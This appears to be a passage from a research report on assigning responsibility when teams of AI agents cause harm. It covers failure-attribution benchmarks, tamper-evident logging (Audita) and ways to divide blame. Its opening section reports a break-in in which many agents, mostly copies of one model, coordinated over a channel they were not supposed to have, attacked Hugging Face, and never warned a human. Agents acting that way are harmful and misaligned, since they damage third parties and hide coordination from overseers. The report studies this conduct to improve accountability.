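The agents' written statements are only partial evidence of why they acted. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about who was responsible were largely unrelated to how they actually compromised with a partner. METR read the reasoning that agents produced while acting. This reasoning may be more reliable than answers to a questionnaire, but it could still leave out the reasons that mattered.

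The break-in also has no comparison group. To measure diffusion of responsibility, one would need to know what the same agents would have done alone with the same opportunity. The agents shared discoveries and reached goals that METR thinks they could not have reached alone, so a single agent might have been just as willing to attack Hugging Face but less able to.

The best evidence about shared responsibility is that no agent warned a human. Refusing to take part would have changed little, but a single warning might have stopped the attack. METR's search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, there would have been a 70% chance of at least one warning. But the agents were far from independent. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator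 from Redwood Research, writes in a summary of the report that most of them ran on one unreleased model. Copies of one model may lack the variation that usually leads at least one person in a crowd to act when the others don't.

One agent considered reporting exposed passwords but decided, in METR's paraphrase, that this was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and did not look for one, and some took their concerns to the other agents instead. The agents may therefore have failed to alert humans as much because they had no obvious way to do so as because the group was large. An experiment could separate these causes by giving every agent a clear way to report and varying how many others it believes have seen the same problem.

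## Can an investigator tell from the record which agent did what?

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could read the agents' transcripts because one company ran all the agents and gave the investigators access. If several firms had run the agents, each would have held only part of the record and had a reason to present its part favourably.

Every method of dividing blame depends on such records. The investigator has to know which agent took which action, in what order, and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the log in the backup example shows that A backed up while B and C skipped. Under the Shapley value, B and C each owe 45. If the log is wrong and A skipped too, each of the three owes 30, so the error adds 15 to what B and C each owe. The order matters because if C could see that B had already skipped, C knew that its own skip would lose the record. No log contains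 what would have happened otherwise, so the investigator has to infer it or run the agents again.

### Naming one culprit from a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 teams of language-model agents. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the *decisive error step*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best results among the methods tested were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent is easier to name because it usually acts several times, so an investigator can pick the wrong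 step and still blame the right agent.

Three methods from October 2026 do much better: DeFA (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), BLADE (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) and EMFA (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Who&When has 126 short logs, averaging about 9 steps, and 58 long ones, averaging about 52.

| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
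|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the original study | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| EMFA | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| EMFA | Who&When, long logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| BLADE | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE | Who&When, long logs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| DeFA | Who&When, all logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer language models explain only part of the improvement. When the same model that DeFA used was shown the whole log and simply asked for the culprit, it found the right step 17.9% of the time. DeFA first works out which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one log, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, a second agent misread it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly blamed step 16.

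A newer method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) mainly reduces how much text the search has to process. In the main tests, which included logs averaging 156 steps, it found the right step 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more often than the best of ten earlier methods, while processing 66–90% less text. *CoLFA* does not compare the method with DeFA or BLADE.

The 80.3% in the last row comes from an easier test. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains runs that originally succeeded but failed after one error was inserted. The right answer is therefore certain, but inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones. When BLADE flagged a decision for misusing information, that decision was the decisive error in 59.5% of cases in one part of Who&When Pro, but in 11.9% in Who&When. Guo and colleagues also found that leftover data gave away the inserted error in 636 of 811 runs in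 that part, and they removed the data before testing.

The larger problem is that these benchmarks allow only one culprit per failure. They define the decisive error by the but-for test, so when all three agents skip their backups at once, there is no decisive error. When only B and C skip, both skips qualify, and the benchmark would count only the earlier one, even if it came first by a millisecond. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that language models looked bad at this task largely because the benchmarks accepted only one. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error and got none of the blame.

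### A record that nobody can secretly change

All of these methods also trust the log. Du and Chen designed Audita for cases where the firms involved might forge or delete entries to avoid paying. It works in six steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key. A message cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it should have, such as moving a crate. The system rejects commands without citations.
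2. At regular intervals, a recorder computes a short code from all the messages in that period, links it to the previous code and publishes it. If anyone later alters or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the code.
3. After an accident, the operator defines the harm as a condition that is either true or false, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita follows the citations back from that event.
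4. It checks whether each command's effect actually happened and contributed to the harm, and discards the commands that fail this check.
5. It grades the remaining candidates by their degree of responsibility, the measure that falls as more other changes are needed to make an action decisive.
6. It runs the incident again with each suspected cause removed. If this does not reduce the risk of harm by a set margin, Audita does not report that cause.

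The fourth step deals with preemption. In the poisoned tea case, it would discard the poisoning because the victim was shot before the poison could work. Omissions count only where an agent had a duty to act. Suppose A and B had a duty to make backups, C did not, and all three skipped them. A and B would each have a degree of 1/2, C would not appear, and a rerun with both missing backups restored would save the record.

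Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models solving school maths problems. A planner set up the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined the answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the true ones. A language model asked to name the culprit had an error of 0.589, and the Shapley value had an error of 0.223. Audita's error was 0.170 when it could see the correct answers to the problems and 0.159 when it could not. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were both causes, so naming only one culprit would miss the other.

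The second test, CulpaBench, contains over 1,000 simulated incidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's average error over five types of incident was 0.000, compared with 0.303 for the best language-model judges and 0.452 for the Shapley value. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never blamed anyone, while the language models always did, although their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. In another type of accident, a robot started up during maintenance and hit a worker because the supervisor had not sent the required halt command. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the researchers listed the supervisor as a candidate.

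These results show that Audita computes its own definition correctly, but they are little evidence that the definition is right, because both tests define the true answer as Audita does, using degrees of responsibility and registered duties. Without its list of duties, Audita's error on the maths problems rose to 0.408, matching a simpler method that removes one step at a time. Audita also loses its advantage when it cannot rerun the agents. On the Who&When logs, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time and the right step 32.1%, about as well as ordinary language-model judges.

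### What Audita takes for granted

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, the first being that an investigator can replay the incident exactly. This requires the same model weights, software and random seeds, and running several replays at once can still change a model's output. If an agent uses a model on another company's servers, the investigator may instead have to run many replays and report how often removing the suspected cause prevented the harm.

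For the record to show which agent did what, the agents must also influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility, though it did not blame anyone wrongly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a channel they were not supposed to have, so a record of their permitted messages could have missed much of the planning.

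The last assumption is that nobody steals a key. A thief could use the key to sign messages as somebody else's agent, and those messages would appear in the record as genuine evidence against that agent.

The calculation also limits how many agents Audita can handle. An analysis took 0.9 seconds with 8 interacting candidates and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each candidate added. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days. Audita also doesn't cover harms that build up gradually, because it needs a specific moment when the harm occurred.

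### Why a cause is not always at fault

Even a perfect record can implicate an innocent agent, because other agents can arrange events so that the harm depends on that agent's ordinary behaviour. Suppose agents A and B must back up and C may skip. If B deliberately skips, C's permitted skip becomes a but-for cause of the loss. Du and Chen prove that no record can prevent this, since the record may be entirely accurate.

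Audita therefore separates *involvement*, which means being a cause, from *culpability*, which also requires the agent to have broken a duty. Evidence of the breach must come from the agent's own verified messages or from its failure to send a required one. In each of 600 simulated incidents, insiders with valid keys arranged for a rule-following agent to be fully involved. Audita never found that agent culpable, and it also identified the insiders.

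The separation lets some harmful behaviour go unpunished. An agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake that causes harm. Du and Chen prove that where such mistakes are possible, no test based only on an agent's own conduct and inputs can clear every agent that followed the rules and also catch every harmful wrong answer. The verdict also depends heavily on who wrote the duties. When the researchers changed the duties but not the facts, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If nobody had assigned duties in the backup example, Audita would find nobody culpable for the lost record.

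### When part of the record is missing

Suppose all three agents had a duty to back up, the log shows that B and C skipped, and A's entry is missing. B and C owe 45 each if A backed up, but 30 each if A also skipped. In their 2021 comparison of blame methods, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty about what the agents did must never raise an agent's blame above what it would be if the facts were known. They call this rule *Blackstone consistency*, after William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

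One way to satisfy the rule is to calculate each agent's blame under every plausible version of events and charge it the lowest result:

| What A did | A's share | B's share | C's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backed up | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Skipped | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Unknown, using the lowest share | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

With the cautious method, the shares no longer add up to the loss, and here the owner is 30 short. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. Using a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The cautious method never assigned an agent too much, but the total blame it assigned fell as uncertainty grew. An agent can be overcharged even when the total stays within the loss. An investigator who assumed that A had backed up would charge B and C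 90 between them, which is the right total, but each would pay 15 too much if A had in fact skipped.

Blackstone consistency also gives firms a reason to lose their logs. If A skipped its backup, losing its entry saves its principal 30. If all three entries are missing, no principal owes anything, because any one of the agents might have backed up, even though at least two must have skipped.

Audita partly solves this by reporting a range. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, each has a degree of 1/2. If someone deletes the second command, the first has a range from 1/2 to 1, and Audita reports who wrote the missing message. The lower end of the range protects the first agent, and the report shows a court where to look. The court could follow Yao's suggestion and hold a missing log against the party that controlled it. If it treated A as having skipped, each firm would pay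 30 and the owner would be compensated in full, but this would be unfair to A's firm if somebody else had destroyed its log.

### Giving the remainder to institutions

In May 2026, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, proposed another way to deal with blame that nobody can be shown to deserve. *Provenance* here means a record of how each decision came about. They define a party's causal contribution as

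P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if that party's decisions were removed or made neutral)

A party that should have foreseen the harm bears responsibility in proportion to this contribution, and other parties bear none. The remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example by setting standards, monitoring or compensating victims. All the shares, including the institutions', sum to 1. Hu and colleagues arrange the results in a *responsibility tensor*, a three-dimensional table indexed by party, harm and kind of responsibility, such as legal or professional. The weights for combining the kinds into one share are set separately for each deployment.

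Under this proposal, an industry fund or a regulator might cover the 30 that Blackstone consistency leaves unpaid. But the formula for causal contribution is again a but-for test, so when all three agents skip, every contribution is zero and institutions answer for the entire loss. When only B and C skip, both contributions are 1, so their shares must be equal. But the definition allows shares of 1/2 each, which leave nothing for institutions, as well as shares of 1/4 each, which leave institutions with the other half.

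Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from an agent's early steps whether its task would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance. On a web-browsing task, one warning sign was a badly chosen search query, seen on average about a quarter of the way through. Such a warning could help someone stop an agent in time. But the researchers relied on their own judgment to attribute the bad query to the developer of the agent's search skill, and the experiments did not test whether that attribution was right.

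### What firms would have to record, and who pays

When agents from different firms cause harm together, each firm's log usually stops at its own boundary. Reid and colleagues call this a *broken attribution chain*. To join the logs, they recommend a shared identity system that links each agent to its principal, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each firm on the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the firm to its account, though it doesn't prove that an action took place. They also want firms in a shared system to report incidents to each other, because a failure that starts in one firm may become visible only in another.

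Logs can conflict about the order of events even when nobody has falsified them. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, notes that putting information from several sources in order is contentious. He favours holding whoever accepts an input and acts on it responsible for doing so, which depends less on tracing events back. If a planning agent leaves out a safety warning and a coding agent then deletes customer data, the coding agent's owner would answer for the deletion. This rule is simpler, but it gives the planning agent's owner little reason to improve the instructions. It also doesn't help with the three skipped backups, where no agent acted on another's message.

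Firms could continuously share the short codes that Audita publishes and hand over the messages behind them only after an accident, because the codes don't reveal the messages. Replay requires more from a firm, which would have to keep the exact version of its model and let an investigator run it. A competitor's lawyer might also want to see the model.

The record takes up little storage. Audita's signed messages are 393 bytes each, so a million of them would need about 400 megabytes. Analysis can also be cheap, as BLADE spent about $1.90 on computing for all 1,228 failed runs in its tests. The larger costs are likely to be in keeping old models runnable, protecting keys and making different firms' systems compatible. To the objection that such requirements favour rich firms, Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of records does. That may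 be true for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a small developer pay its share of the costs.

Without a requirement to keep records, firms may also record too little. Hu and colleagues argue that safety tests of how components work together benefit the whole market, but the firm that runs them bears the cost, so each firm does best by running none. A joint log has the same problem, and it may also provide evidence against the firm that keeps it. Hu and colleagues therefore want regulators to make measurable attribution a condition of entering the market. A marketplace or other shared platform could impose a similar condition on the firms that connect their agents to it, run the common log itself and recover the cost through a fee on each message. Firms whose agents send the most messages would then pay the most, although an agent can help cause a loss without sending any, as happened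 with the three skipped backups.
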